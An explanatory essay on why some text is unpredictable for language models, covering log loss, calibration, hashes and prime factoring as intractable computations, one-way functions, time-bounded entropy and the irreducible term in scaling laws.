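# Text Whose Prediction Requires Hidden Facts or Intractable Computation

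## What do the four examples show, and what does log loss measure?

A large language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Developers train it on an enormous collection of existing writing, repeatedly adjusting it to give slightly more probability to whatever came next. Some of that writing contains words that were effortless for the author but that no reader could have predicted, and the model still incurs a penalty for giving them low probability. The penalty might lead the model to work out the missing answer or form a better picture of the world, or it might be one that no amount of training removes.

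Four kinds of passage make the problem concrete. All of them come from *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), a short post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s. (GPT is OpenAI's name for its language models; Yudkowsky uses it for models of that type.)

Suppose a web page prints a cryptographic hash, followed by the sentence it came from. A hash function turns text of any length into a fixed-length string that looks random. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Computing a sentence's hash takes a fraction of a second, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the sentence from its hash other than guessing sentences and hashing each one to check for a match. The page's author started with the sentence, computed its hash, and printed the hash first. Someone reading from left to right has the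 hash and needs the sentence. If the sentence is short, probably only one plausible sentence matches the hash, so the page in a sense already contains the answer, but the reader lacks the computing time to extract it.

A table of large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors, has the same structure. The author multiplied two primes to get each number, but the reader has to factor it to predict what comes next. Factoring 15 is trivial, but no published method can factor the product of two primes of several hundred digits on existing computers. Multiplication of large primes is a standard candidate for a one-way function. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) defines a one-way function as one that an efficient program can compute but that no efficient program can reverse on typical inputs, except with negligible probability. Cryptographers believe such functions exist,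 though nobody has proved it.

Predicting the results of a scientific paper, by contrast, requires an observation that the reader lacks. The method section might explain that forty mice received a drug or a placebo and that the researchers measured their tumours after six weeks. The researchers know the results because they ran the experiment and read the instruments. A reader who stops at the end of the methods can't calculate the results from the preceding text, although earlier studies and some pharmacology will make certain results more likely than others. A dated news report is similar. The reporter heard the verdict in the courtroom, while a reader who has got as far as "the jury found the defendant" has only the background paragraphs and whatever they already knew about trials.

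In the hash and product examples, predicting the next words requires an *intractable computation*. The preceding text contains all the inputs, but using them takes more computation than the reader can do. In the results and verdict examples, a *hidden fact* determines the next words, and the preceding text neither states that fact nor gives the reader enough to derive it.

### How training scores a guess

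Language models read and write in tokens, which are chunks of characters from a fixed list. A token may be a whole word or a fragment. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the name DEEPSEEK, which a model may receive as D/EEP/SEE/K. In next-token training, the model takes the text so far and produces a probability for every token on the list. The training program then compares this prediction with the token that actually came next, computes a penalty, and adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller. It uses the same formula for every token, from the last word of a proverb to the first word after a hash, whether or not the model could reasonably be expected to predict it.

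Current models learn to predict text in the first stage of training, called pretraining, which produces a "base model". Developers then train them to complete tasks and give helpful answers, as Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out in *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After that, a model's outputs are no longer pure predictions. The argument about hashes and news reports concerns pretraining and the base model.

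The penalty is the *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. A token that received probability 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit, one that received 1/4 has a loss of 2 bits, and one that received 1/1,024 has a loss of 10 bits. If the model gave the correct token probability 1, the loss is 0. Since the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the losses add up, and the total for a hidden sentence is the same whether the model predicts it in three pieces or thirty.

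A fair coin shows how log loss behaves when there is nothing to find out. On a page that lists coin flips, a predictor that gives heads and tails 50% each has a loss of exactly 1 bit per flip. One that gives heads 90% has a loss of only 0.15 bits when heads comes up but 3.32 when tails does. Since each happens half the time, its average is about 1.74 bits. At 99%, the average rises to 3.3 bits. No choice of probabilities gets the average below 1 bit unless the predictor has some information about the toss.

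The general rule behind the example is an identity. If *p* stands for the true probabilities of the continuations and *q* for the predictor's, then

expected log loss = entropy of *p* + KL divergence of *q* from *p*

or, written out,

Σ *p* log(1/*q*) = Σ *p* log(1/*p*) + Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*).

The entropy is the average loss of a predictor that uses the true probabilities. It is a property of the text, so the predictor can't change it. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the additional average loss from using the wrong probabilities. It is never negative, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p*. For the overconfident coin guesser, the entropy is 1 bit and the KL divergence is 0.74 bits. In running text, both terms depend on the preceding text, so the relevant entropy is the *conditional* entropy, the uncertainty about the next token that remains once that text is known.

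People who train models have interpreted their loss curves this way for some years. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, a 2020 paper, interpreted the loss as the intrinsic entropy of the data plus a KL term, assuming the KL term would fall to zero with infinite data, model size and computation. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, attributes the floor to information that is relevant to the output but missing from the input. That description fits the mouse trial and the verdict well.

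It fits the prime factors badly. Given the product, and a convention that the smaller factor comes first, the true distribution puts all its probability on one answer. The entropy is therefore zero, and all of the model's loss counts as KL divergence, formally an error that a better predictor would avoid. Majumdar's own scheme puts arithmetic among the tasks where perfect reliability is possible because the input determines the output. The identity does not account for how much computation the prediction requires. The same problem arises when a text gives the hash of a password of thirty random letters, followed by the password. A predictor with unlimited computation could try all the candidates and have almost no loss on the password, but one that cannot reverse the hash loses about 141 bits, or 4.7 per letter, the same as if the hash were not there. Finzi and colleagues introduce a separate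 quantity, time-bounded entropy, for the loss that remains when computation is limited.

The same limitation affects measurements on real text. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) reported a loss of about 0.638 bits per byte (roughly, per character of English) for Kimi-K2-Base, a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It also extrapolated from the losses of published models to a working floor of about 0.593. If that floor is correct, only 7% of the model's loss could still be removed. But the settings allowed just 512 bytes of context, so some of the floor may be uncertainty that a longer passage would resolve. Extrapolating from existing models also cannot distinguish a coin flip from a hash that all of those models failed to reverse, because both would add the same constant to every loss curve.

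### What the best available guess looks like

Log loss still distinguishes good guesses from bad ones when a predictor cannot work out the answer. *Aren’t AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, another page of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, gives a medical example. A doctor's report describes a patient with sudden confusion and tremors, then gives the level of ammonia in the blood. The model has to guess this level, which the doctor copied from a measurement. It gives 70% to "elevated", 20% to "normal" and 10% to everything else. The recorded level is "normal", so the loss is 2.32 bits, compared with 0.51 bits if it had been "elevated". Training then shifts the model a little towards the reasoning that favoured "normal".

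One such shift improves the model only if "elevated" had too much probability. Over many reports, though, the shifts move the probability toward the actual frequency. In the usual design, the model computes a score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities. Each training example raises the correct token's score in proportion to one minus its probability, and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's probability. Suppose ten reports look the same to the model, seven of them say "elevated", and the model gives "elevated" a probability of 70%. Those seven raise its score by 0.3 each, or 2.1 in total, and the other three lower it by 0.7 each, also 2.1 in total. The changes cancel, which they would not do at any other probability.

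The result is a *calibrated guess*, whose probabilities match how often each continuation occurs, given what the predictor can work out. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain this in terms of "easy wins". If a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them, lowering its confidence on that group would reduce its loss, and pretraining should already have found such a simple improvement. They tested the idea on models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, using four sets of questions. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated. Calibration was not reliable after the later training that turns a base model into an assistant, or when a model wrote out its reasoning before answering. The evidence therefore supports calibration on ordinary question-answering for base models, which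 are trained to minimize log loss, but it does not directly cover hashes or courtroom verdicts.

A model can also be calibrated without knowing much. Kalai and colleagues note that a model can satisfy their version of calibration with no knowledge of the language, by spreading its probability evenly over everything. Someone who gives each of 365 days an equal chance of being a stranger's birthday is calibrated, with a log loss of 8.5 bits. A calibrated predictor can lower its loss further by telling cases apart. Suppose half of a hospital's ammonia tests come back elevated. A predictor that always gives 50% has a loss of 1 bit per report. Another might use liver disease to divide the reports into two equal groups, in which 90% and 10% of the tests are elevated. If it predicts those rates, it is also calibrated, but its average loss is 0.47 bits because it has learned how liver disease relates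 to ammonia. A model can benefit in this way from trying to predict facts it never sees.

Text encrypted with a sound cipher offers no such clues. Kalai and colleagues consider prompts of the form "What is the decryption of h?", where the message is random and the model does not have the key. They show that a calibrated model that cannot break the cipher will give a wrong decryption nearly every time it answers, because the encrypted text gives it no usable reason to prefer one message to another.

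### What Yudkowsky claimed

Yudkowsky wrote his post to rebut the argument that a system trained on human writing can become at most as capable as the humans who wrote it. He answered that there is no law by which "a predictor only needs to be as intelligent as the generator". The hash is the clearest example, because a child with the right software can write a line that no human could have predicted.

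He drew a contrast with generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces samples and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. A GAN's generator could make up a sentence, hash it, and print the hash followed by the sentence. The two would match, and the generator would only have computed in the easy direction, from sentence to hash. A model can't do this in next-token training, because somebody else chose the sentence. A commenter under the post argued that a model trained purely on prediction, if asked to write such a page, would print a meaningless hash character by character and then an unrelated sentence. Base rates are its best prediction at every step, even though the finished page is plainly fake. This thought experiment shows that a model can be very good at predicting text and still produce unconvincing text.

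Yudkowsky concedes in the post, about the table of products and factors, that "GPT obviously isn't going to predict that successfully for significantly-sized primes". He meant the example to show that the task has no ceiling at the human level, and it does, since one passage that no human can predict is enough. He also made what sounds like a larger claim, that the training task "is harder than being an actual human". When a reader objected that human brains also work at predicting their sensory inputs, a task of much the same generality and difficulty, he restated the claim as being an actual human is not enough to solve GPT's task. That version is hard to dispute. It is less clear what it implies about the models that training will actually produce, and this was the main point of contention in the replies.

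There are three separate questions here, and the first is what a perfect predictor would do. With unlimited computation and the true statistics of text, it would factor every product and recover the password from its hash. Its loss on a coin flip would still be 1 bit, and its guess about the mouse trial would be exactly calibrated. Yudkowsky and Soares have this kind of predictor in mind when they write that a model able to predict a physicist's novel answer, the first time it appears, must be able to reason about physics at least as well as the physicist. That claim is reasonable, but its importance depends almost entirely on whether a model can make such a prediction.

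An efficient predictor presumably could not solve the examples with the large products and the random password, though this rests on cryptographic assumptions and decades of failed attempts rather than a proof. It could still predict the trial and the verdict to the extent that the available clues bear on them and take little enough computation to use. Training produces one particular network, shaped by small adjustments on a finite amount of text. It could fail to find a computation even if a short, fast program could carry it out and doing so would reduce the loss.

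## When is the loss irreducible, and for which predictor?

Suppose a document gives the SHA-256 hash of a random 128-bit string and then the string itself, one bit at a time. There are 2¹²⁸ such strings and 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes, so if SHA-256 spreads its outputs as evenly as it appears to, the chance that a second string has the same hash is about 1 in 2¹²⁸. The hash therefore almost certainly identifies the string, and the conditional entropy of the string given its hash is practically zero. But a predictor that can't search through the possible strings can't use the hash, so it gives each bit a probability of 1/2 and has a total loss of 128 bits on the string.

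If the predictor can hash 2ᵗ candidate strings before each guess, its total loss falls to about 128 − *t* bits. With *t* = 40, or about a trillion candidates, it can at first test only one in 2⁸⁸ of the possible strings, which barely helps. Once it has seen 88 bits, only 40 are unknown, and it can test every possible completion. One completion matches the hash, so the predictor knows the last 40 bits and its total loss is about 88 bits. To save one more bit, it has to start the search one bit earlier, when there are twice as many candidates, so each bit saved doubles the computation. Finding the last ten bits takes only 1,024 hashes, while finding all 128 would take about 3.4 × 10³⁸, or some ten billion billion years at a trillion hashes a second.

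The loss on a record of 128 fair coin flips is 128 bits, however long the predictor works. Predicting a password from its hash can be much easier. If someone picked the password uniformly at random from a list of about a million (2²⁰) common passwords, a predictor that knows the list but can't compute hashes has a loss of 20 bits, while one that can hash the whole list has almost none.

| What the predictor has to foresee | Loss with no search | Loss with 2⁴⁰ tests per guess | Loss with unlimited computation |
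|---|---|---|---|
| 128 coin flips | 128 bits | 128 bits | 128 bits |
| A random 128-bit string, after its hash | 128 bits | about 88 bits | about 0 |
| A password from a list of 2²⁰, after its hash | 20 bits | about 0 | about 0 |

Only the coin flips are unpredictable for lack of information. The results of a drug trial are also missing from the text, but somebody could add them. Majumdar makes this distinction by splitting the irreducible loss into a part that a richer input would remove and a part that would remain with any input. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) hypothesizes that the conditional entropy of the next token falls gradually, as a power law in the number of preceding tokens. So even for a predictor with unlimited computation, the irreducible loss depends on how much text it is given.

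### One-way functions and pseudorandom text

The figures for the hashed 128-bit string assume that there is no shortcut from hash to string, nothing faster than trying candidates. Cryptographers study this property in functions whose input length *n* can grow. For a one-way function *f*, the exact condition is that every efficient algorithm *A*, given *f*(*x*) for a uniformly random *x*, almost always fails to return *x* or any other input with the same output:

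Pr[ *f*(*A*(*f*(*x*))) = *f*(*x*) ] < negl(*n*).

"Efficient" means that running time grows no faster than some polynomial in *n*, and "negligible" means eventually smaller than 1/*n*ᶜ for every constant *c*. Finzi and colleagues also let *A* use an advice string of polynomial length, prepared in advance with unlimited computation. A trained network's parameters can be treated as such a string, so if *f* is one-way, no network of polynomial size inverts it, however the network was trained. The definition does not strictly apply to SHA-256, because its output length is fixed.

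A *pseudorandom generator* is an efficient program that stretches a short random seed into a longer string, which no efficient algorithm can distinguish from truly random bits with more than negligible advantage. Cryptographers can build one from any one-way function. JAX, a machine learning library, generates its random numbers in roughly this way, by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on with the seed as the key.

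In 1982 Andrew Yao gave an equivalent condition, the next-bit test. A generator passes if no efficient predictor that has read the string so far can guess the next bit with a probability more than negligibly above 1/2. An indistinguishable string must pass, because a predictor that did better could serve as a detector. It would be right more than half the time on the generator's output but only half the time on truly random bits. An efficient predictor's log loss is therefore about 1 bit for every pseudorandom bit. Suppose a page prints a million bits generated from a 256-bit seed. A predictor with unlimited computation can work out the seed from the first few hundred bits and predict the rest, so its total loss is at most about 256 bits, while an efficient predictor's is about a million.

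Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, prove a related result for a text that, like the hash page, puts the output before the input. Their text consists of 2*n* pseudorandom bits followed by the *n*-bit seed that produced them. Its entropy is only *n* bits, because the seed determines the rest. A file compressor can reach that figure by storing only the seed, but a next-token predictor has to give probabilities for the pseudorandom bits before the seed appears. If one-way functions exist, then for any ε > 0 and large enough *n*, every efficient predictor has an expected loss at least (1 − ε)*n* bits above the entropy.

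The proof shows that a good predictor could be used to detect the generator's outputs. A model with a smaller excess would have to give many of these outputs a noticeably higher probability than uniform guessing does. A test could then flag any string to which the model gives unusually high probability. It would seldom flag truly random strings, because the model's probabilities add up to 1 and so can't be far above uniform for most strings. The test would therefore distinguish the generator's outputs from random strings, which contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom generator. This argument places the whole excess in the pseudorandom bits and doesn't determine how much the model loses on the seed afterwards.

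Mazor and colleagues also consider the case where no one-way functions exist, including ones that are hard to invert only at infinitely many input lengths. In that case, by a 1989 theorem of Russell Impagliazzo and Michael Luby, any binary text that an efficient program could generate would have an efficient predictor very close to the true distribution. So for such text, there can be a substantial gap between efficient prediction and prediction with unlimited computation only if one-way functions exist.

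"Efficient" here includes any polynomial-time algorithm, but such an algorithm may need far more steps than a network performs for one token, and training might never find it. Finzi and colleagues think milder gaps probably matter in machine learning too, such as the gap between what a fixed number of layers can compute and what a longer calculation can.

### Entropy for a limited predictor

If the irreducible loss depends on the predictor, the definition of entropy can include the predictor. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, did this by choosing a set *V* of permitted prediction rules and defining

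H*ᵥ*(*Y*|*X*) = the lowest expected log loss on *Y*, given *X*, that any rule in *V* can reach.

The conditional *V*-entropy H*ᵥ*(*Y*|*X*) is the infimum of the expected log loss over the rules in *V* for predicting *Y* from *X*. It is an infimum because there may be no single best rule. When *V* contains every possible rule, this is the ordinary conditional entropy. When *V* contains only efficient rules, a random string keeps most or all of its entropy even if the predictor sees a sound hash of it. *V* could also be limited to the functions that one network architecture can represent. Enlarging *V* never raises the loss. The *V-information* that *X* carries about *Y* is the reduction in loss from seeing *X*, or H*ᵥ*(*Y*) − H*ᵥ*(*Y*|*X*).

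Xu and colleagues use encrypted messages to illustrate V-information, the information that predictors in a set *V* can use. Anyone with unlimited computation can decrypt an RSA-encrypted message, so the encrypted and plain versions contain the same classical information about any label. But if *V* is a set of ordinary language-processing functions, the encrypted version has about zero V-information about the label, and decrypting it raises that figure. Classical information cannot increase this way, by the data processing inequality. V-information also depends on direction. The input of a one-way function is highly informative about the output, but the output is of little use for finding the input.

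Finzi and colleagues added an explicit time limit and a charge for the length of the program. Let *T* be the time limit. Among all programs that can compute and sample from a probability distribution within that time, take the program *P*\* that minimizes

|*P*| + E[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)],

where |*P*| is the program's length in bits and the second term is its expected log loss on the data *X*. The length of *P*\* is the *epiplexity* S*ₜ*(*X*), and its expected log loss is the *time-bounded entropy* H*ₜ*(*X*). The sum is the length of a message that first transmits the program and then transmits the data in a code based on its predictions.

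In machine learning, *X* is normally the whole dataset, so the program's length is counted once for many documents. A rule that takes 10,000 bits to write down and saves a tenth of a bit per document belongs in the best program for a million documents, where it saves 100,000 bits, but not for 50,000 documents, where it saves 5,000. For the smaller collection, that tenth of a bit per document stays in the time-bounded entropy, even though the rule would be quick to run.

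A page of coin flips has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, since a very short program can assign every outcome the same probability. A page of alternating zeros and ones has little of either. Finzi and colleagues prove that pseudorandom output belongs with the coin flips. For a generator that stretches *k* random bits to *n*, with at most an advantage of ε(*k*) for any efficient algorithm that tries to detect it, their Theorem 9 states

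*n* − 2 − *n*ε(*k*) < H(output) ≤ *n* + *c*, and S(output) ≤ *c* + *n*ε(*k*).

Here the time limit is polynomial and *c* is a constant. The time-bounded entropy is nearly the full *n* bits, and there is almost nothing to learn. Learning the generator's code wouldn't help, even though the generator is a short, fast program. Without the seed, an efficient predictor that knows the code still can't guess each bit with probability better than 1/2, so storing the code would only lengthen the model's program.

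The theoretical results on how much structure data can contain are weaker. Assuming one-way functions exist, Finzi and colleagues prove that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. They call this a very modest amount, far below the growth they see in some natural data. For real datasets, they estimate epiplexity by training networks. The simpler of their two methods measures the area between the loss curve and its final level. This area is small for random data, where the loss never falls, and for a trivial pattern, where it falls at once. It is large when the loss falls substantially over a long stretch of training. The epiplexity of a typical dataset is still orders of magnitude smaller than its random content. These measurements depend on the networks and training runs used, so they don't establish how much structure the best efficient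 program could extract.

The order of a text matters to a limited predictor in a way that it can't for an unlimited one. Classically, the uncertainty about *X* plus the remaining uncertainty about *Y* equals the uncertainty about *Y* plus what remains about *X*. Theorem 13 of Finzi and colleagues shows that this fails under a polynomial time limit. Let *f* be a one-way permutation, a one-way function that pairs every *n*-bit string with a different *n*-bit string. Let *X* be a random string and *Y* = *f*(*X*). Then

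H(*X*|*Y*) + H(*Y*) > H(*Y*|*X*) + H(*X*) + ω(log *n*),

where ω(log *n*) stands for something that grows faster than any multiple of log *n*. If the text gives *X* first, the predictor pays *n* bits for it and almost nothing for *Y*, which it can compute. If *Y* comes first, it pays *n* bits for what looks like a random string, and then pays again for *X*. The cellular-automaton experiments in the same paper show such a gap in trained networks.

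The guaranteed gap is much smaller than the 128 bits of the hash example. A one-way function can still reveal half of its input, for instance by copying that half into the output and scrambling only the rest. To conclude that a predictor incurs a loss of all 128 bits, we must also assume that SHA-256 leaks nothing useful about them.

Finzi and colleagues also conclude that no efficient model can both fit a one-way function in the forward direction and obey Bayes' theorem. A model that has learned how common each input is and what *f* does to it has, in principle, enough information to infer the input from the output, but it lacks the computation to do so. A network could therefore learn exactly how a hash works and still be no better at predicting the hash page.

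### The constant in scaling laws

Developers often use "irreducible loss" for something else, a number in a fitted formula. A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. The best-known form, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 and which people call the Chinchilla law, is

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ,

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens, and the other symbols constants that researchers fit to the losses of many trained models. As *N* and *D* grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero and leave *E*. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026), which lists both the original fit and a re-estimation by Besiroglu and colleagues from 2024, follows the usual reading of *E* as the entropy of natural text, as does *Parallel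 Scaling Law for Language Models* (2025).

But *E* is an extrapolation. It is the loss at which the curve would level off if it kept its assumed shape, so it can depend heavily on which shape is chosen. *Scaling Laws for Code* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) fitted two laws to 117 models trained on program code, with 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters and 2 to 128 billion tokens. The Chinchilla law gave an *E* of 0.2193, while the newer Farseer law, in which the benefit of more data depends on the size of the model, has a limit of zero. Farseer fitted the 117 runs slightly better, with an average relative error of 0.82% instead of 1.03%, and was also closer on three larger held-out runs.

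The best of those larger runs had a loss of 0.2538. According to the Chinchilla fit, 86% of that was irreducible, while according to the Farseer fit none of it was. The formulas disagree even at a model size that Luo and colleagues trained. For 3.8 billion parameters and unlimited data, Chinchilla gives a loss of about 0.23 and Farseer about 0.18. It is hard to accept that the data's entropy is zero, although Luo and colleagues suggest that performance may have no theoretical ceiling. Code repositories contain randomly generated keys, for example, and no amount of scaling will make a new one predictable. The Farseer formula, which fits better, probably describes the range of the experiments well but becomes inaccurate somewhere beyond it.

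Other fitted parameters can also absorb an error in *E*. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refitted the losses of six models from Pythia, a family of openly available models in many sizes. Leaving out *E* changed the estimated exponent by nearly a factor of two. Subtracting *E* before fitting requires an extremely accurate value, which is often available only from the fit itself. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* deals with this problem by repeating its analysis with values of *E* from 18% below its preferred value for recent web text to 5% above.

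A fitted scaling law may include a positive constant even when the true minimum loss is zero. Sparse autoencoders are networks that compress the internal activity of another model into a small number of active components and then reconstruct it. A large enough autoencoder could reconstruct everything perfectly, yet *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports substantially worse fits without an irreducible term. The paper tentatively suggests that the activity mixes components with different amounts of structure, and that the least structured ones improve very slowly as the autoencoder grows. In its tests, the exponent was about 0.04 for pure noise, compared with 0.26 for the activity of a small language model. At those rates, a thousandfold increase in size removes 83% of the reducible loss for the model's activity but only 24% for the noise. Over a limited range of sizes,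 loss that falls so slowly is easy to mistake for a constant.

The loss curve for hashed strings would look even flatter. A predictor that used a thousandfold increase in computation entirely for search would reduce the loss by only 10 of the 128 bits, and a predictor that doesn't search wouldn't reduce it at all. *E* therefore includes the loss on these strings and is best read as a forecast for models trained like those in the fit. It would equal the entropy of the text only if the assumed curve were right and none of the remaining loss came from a lack of computation.

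### Sorting individual tokens

Average loss over a corpus doesn't separate reducible from irreducible loss, so some researchers have looked at individual tokens. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) give the example that predicting the next word after "Vänern is the largest lake in" requires knowledge, whereas many words could follow "Vänern is". The true probabilities for ordinary text are unknown, so they used a larger model's predictions instead. If the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model's prediction was uncertain and the 65-billion-parameter version's was nearly certain, they labelled the token knowable. If both predictions were about equally uncertain, they labelled it unknowable.

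They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the small model's internal activity, to predict the label without consulting the large model. They tested it on Wikipedia articles written after the models' training data ended. Given one knowable and one unknowable token, the probe ranked them correctly 93% of the time, where chance is 50%. A rule based only on the small model's uncertainty was right 54% of the time. The probe still reached 79% on program code, although it was trained only on Wikipedia. These figures exclude borderline tokens. Including them lowered the probe's accuracy in labelling single tokens from about 85% to about 75%. The small model's internal activity evidently contains some indication of whether a better-informed model would know a missing name or date.

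A second test, by Ahdritz and colleagues, doesn't need a larger model. It gives the model a prompt with one of the model's own guesses filled in, followed by the same prompt again. If the model only lacks a fact, it should tend to adopt the guess, and if many continuations are possible, it should tend to ignore it. On the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, again with labels from the 65-billion-parameter one, the test ranked pairs correctly 68% of the time, compared with 56% for the simple uncertainty rule. On Pythia models it did no better than chance.

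Neither test separates noise from intractable computation. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that their unknowable class includes tokens the larger model fails to predict for lack of knowledge. It would also include a hashed string, since the larger model can't reverse the hash either. The repeated prompt is more promising in principle, because the same hash always goes with the same string. A model that had learned this would adopt the hint, while it should ignore a hint about a fresh coin flip. But they ran the test on Wikipedia text, and even if it worked on hashes, it would show only that the answer was fixed. A model might also adopt the hint about Vänern because the answer is fixed, though in that case it needs a fact from another document rather than a long calculation.

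Comparing several models can also miss error that they share. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* measures how much the loss falls when one pools the predictions of similar models, such as ones that differ only in their random starting point. This reduction is the part of the error that disagreement between the models reveals. As model size increased, it shrank more slowly than the error the models had in common, so it made up a growing share of the total. On a hashed string, though, every model gives each bit a probability of 1/2, so the models agree perfectly and pooling their predictions does not reduce the loss.

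*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses a single-example version of V-information to measure how much an input helps a given kind of model predict one particular answer. This measure would be about zero for both the coin flip and the hashed string, because the preceding text doesn't help the model predict either one. Only someone who knows how the author produced the text, such as an experimenter who computed the hashes, can tell the two cases apart.

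## Can a network be trained to reverse a hash or factor a large number?

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a network cannot be trained to predict a random 128-bit string from its SHA-256 hash, even with almost unlimited practice. A short program can supply that practice by picking a random string, computing its hash, and printing the hash followed by the string. An ordinary computer can produce millions of these pages a minute. But a network that learned to predict the string from the hash would be a code-breaking tool, which the assumptions rule out.

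Let *f* be a one-way function, meaning that it is easy to compute but no efficient algorithm can reverse it on typical inputs. Suppose that some efficient training procedure, run on pages that show *f*(*x*) and then *x*, produced a network that often predicted *x* correctly. Someone who wanted to reverse *f* could then choose random inputs, apply *f*, and write the training pages themselves. They could train the network on those pages, give it the output they wanted to reverse, and read off its prediction. Each step is efficient, so the whole process would be an efficient algorithm for reversing *f*. That contradicts the definition of *f*, so no such training procedure exists.

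The argument applies to any architecture and training method, and to networks that are only partly successful. If a network's average loss on *x* is *L* bits, then a string sampled from its predictions is correct with an average probability of at least 2⁻ᴸ. With a loss of 20 bits, about one sample in a million would be right, and an attacker could check each sample by hashing it. A network with a low loss on these pages would therefore make the function easy to reverse. Finzi and colleagues use the 2⁻ᴸ bound to prove that a one-way permutation is harder to predict in one order than in the other.

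The formal definition doesn't cover SHA-256, but the same reasoning works with concrete numbers. Suppose a developer uses 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, or about 2⁹⁰, to train a network. Finding a random 128-bit string from its hash by trying candidates takes about 2¹²⁷ hashes on average. If the training produced a network that could reverse the hash, it would be an attack requiring at least a hundred billion times less computation than trying candidates. Gradient descent could conceivably find a weakness that two decades of cryptanalysis have missed, but there is no reason to expect it. Memorizing examples wouldn't help much, since a trillion stored pairs would cover only one string in about 3 × 10²⁶.

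### Where the argument does not apply

It doesn't apply to small inputs. There are only about a million 20-bit strings, so a network could memorize all of their hashes, just as it could memorize that 15 is 3 × 5.

A function can also look scrambled and still have a shortcut. Networks learn to predict some weak pseudorandom generators, and in principle a network could find a shortcut unknown to the page's author.

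The argument also assumes that an attacker can generate the training pages. This is true of public-key encryption, where anyone can encrypt a message but only the owner of the private key can decrypt it. A million examples under the same public key give a network nothing that an attacker couldn't have made. But if a company encrypts its messages with a secret key and later publishes them, each followed by the original, outsiders could not have produced those pairs. These pairs may contain enough information to identify the key.

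Whether a network could use that information depends on the cipher. Designers of serious ciphers try to make the key impractical to recover even from a huge number of pairs, but this is a separate assumption, and some ciphers fail badly. *Cellular Automata in Cryptographic Random Generators* (2013) describes a complete encryption system, built from simple grids of cells, that a cryptanalyst named Bao broke with only hundreds of chosen messages and very little computation. If the key appears elsewhere in the training text, the task is easier still, because the network can store the key, and decrypting with it takes little computation. Tables of products have a similar weakness when the author reuses primes. Euclid's algorithm quickly finds any prime that two products share, and a network could memorize a few primes that recur often enough.

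Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. If someone found a fast way to factor, the argument would no longer apply to tables of products and factors, though training still might not find the method.

### Factors after their product

Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, apply this reasoning to text very like Yudkowsky's table. Each document has the form "The prime factors of *m* are *p*₁ × *p*₂", where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are large random primes. They assume that any given polynomial-time algorithm factors such products at most 1% of the time once the primes are long enough.

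A program that doesn't have to work from left to right can write these documents quickly. It picks two primes, multiplies them, and prints the product before the factors. Cao and Vempala observe that no efficient next-token model can match it. Given the opening words and a number, a model with the correct next-token probabilities would go on to print the factors, and so would be a factoring algorithm. For any such model, the statistical distance between its documents and the real ones is at least 0.99 once the numbers are long enough. (This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same document.)

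The same paper's main theorem, which concerns recurrent neural networks, seems to contradict this. These networks read a text one token at a time and carry a working memory forward. A checker reads the beginning of a real document and the next *k* tokens, which come either from the same document or from the model, and outputs yes or no. Its *advantage* is the difference between how often it outputs yes for the model's continuations and how often it does so for the real ones, averaged over positions in the document. Cao and Vempala prove that minimizing log loss gives a model against which no checker of limited size and running time has an advantage above a chosen ε. With probability at least 0.9, the developer needs to try only two network sizes.

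Multiplication is easy, so a small checker can test whether the printed factors have the right product. If ε is small enough that one wrong answer in a document matters to the average, the theorem implies that a network with the lowest possible loss will usually print the right factors, which an efficient network cannot do.

The proof shows how both results can hold. Suppose a checker can tell the model's continuations from real ones with advantage α. Then a model that gives less probability to the continuations the checker flags can lower the loss by at least α²/4*k* nats per token. If a slightly larger network can make this correction, but training one barely reduces the loss, then no useful checker exists. This argument doesn't require knowing what the checker would be.

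But the corrected model still has to produce probabilities for one token at a time. To find the probability of the next digit, it must consider every possible *k*-token continuation and see which ones the checker would flag. For a page of factors, that amounts to trying every candidate factor and multiplying. The network can do this with a modest number of parts if it runs for long enough. The theorem's limit on its size is polynomial, on the order of (*k*²/ε⁴)(ℓ + *k*) for checkers of size ℓ, but the limit on its running time is

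τ · (*k*2ᵏ)^O(*k*/ε²),

where τ is the checker's running time. For a factor of 100 digits, 2ᵏ is already about 10³⁰, before the formula raises it to a further power. That is ample time to factor by brute force, so the theorem is compatible with factoring being hard.

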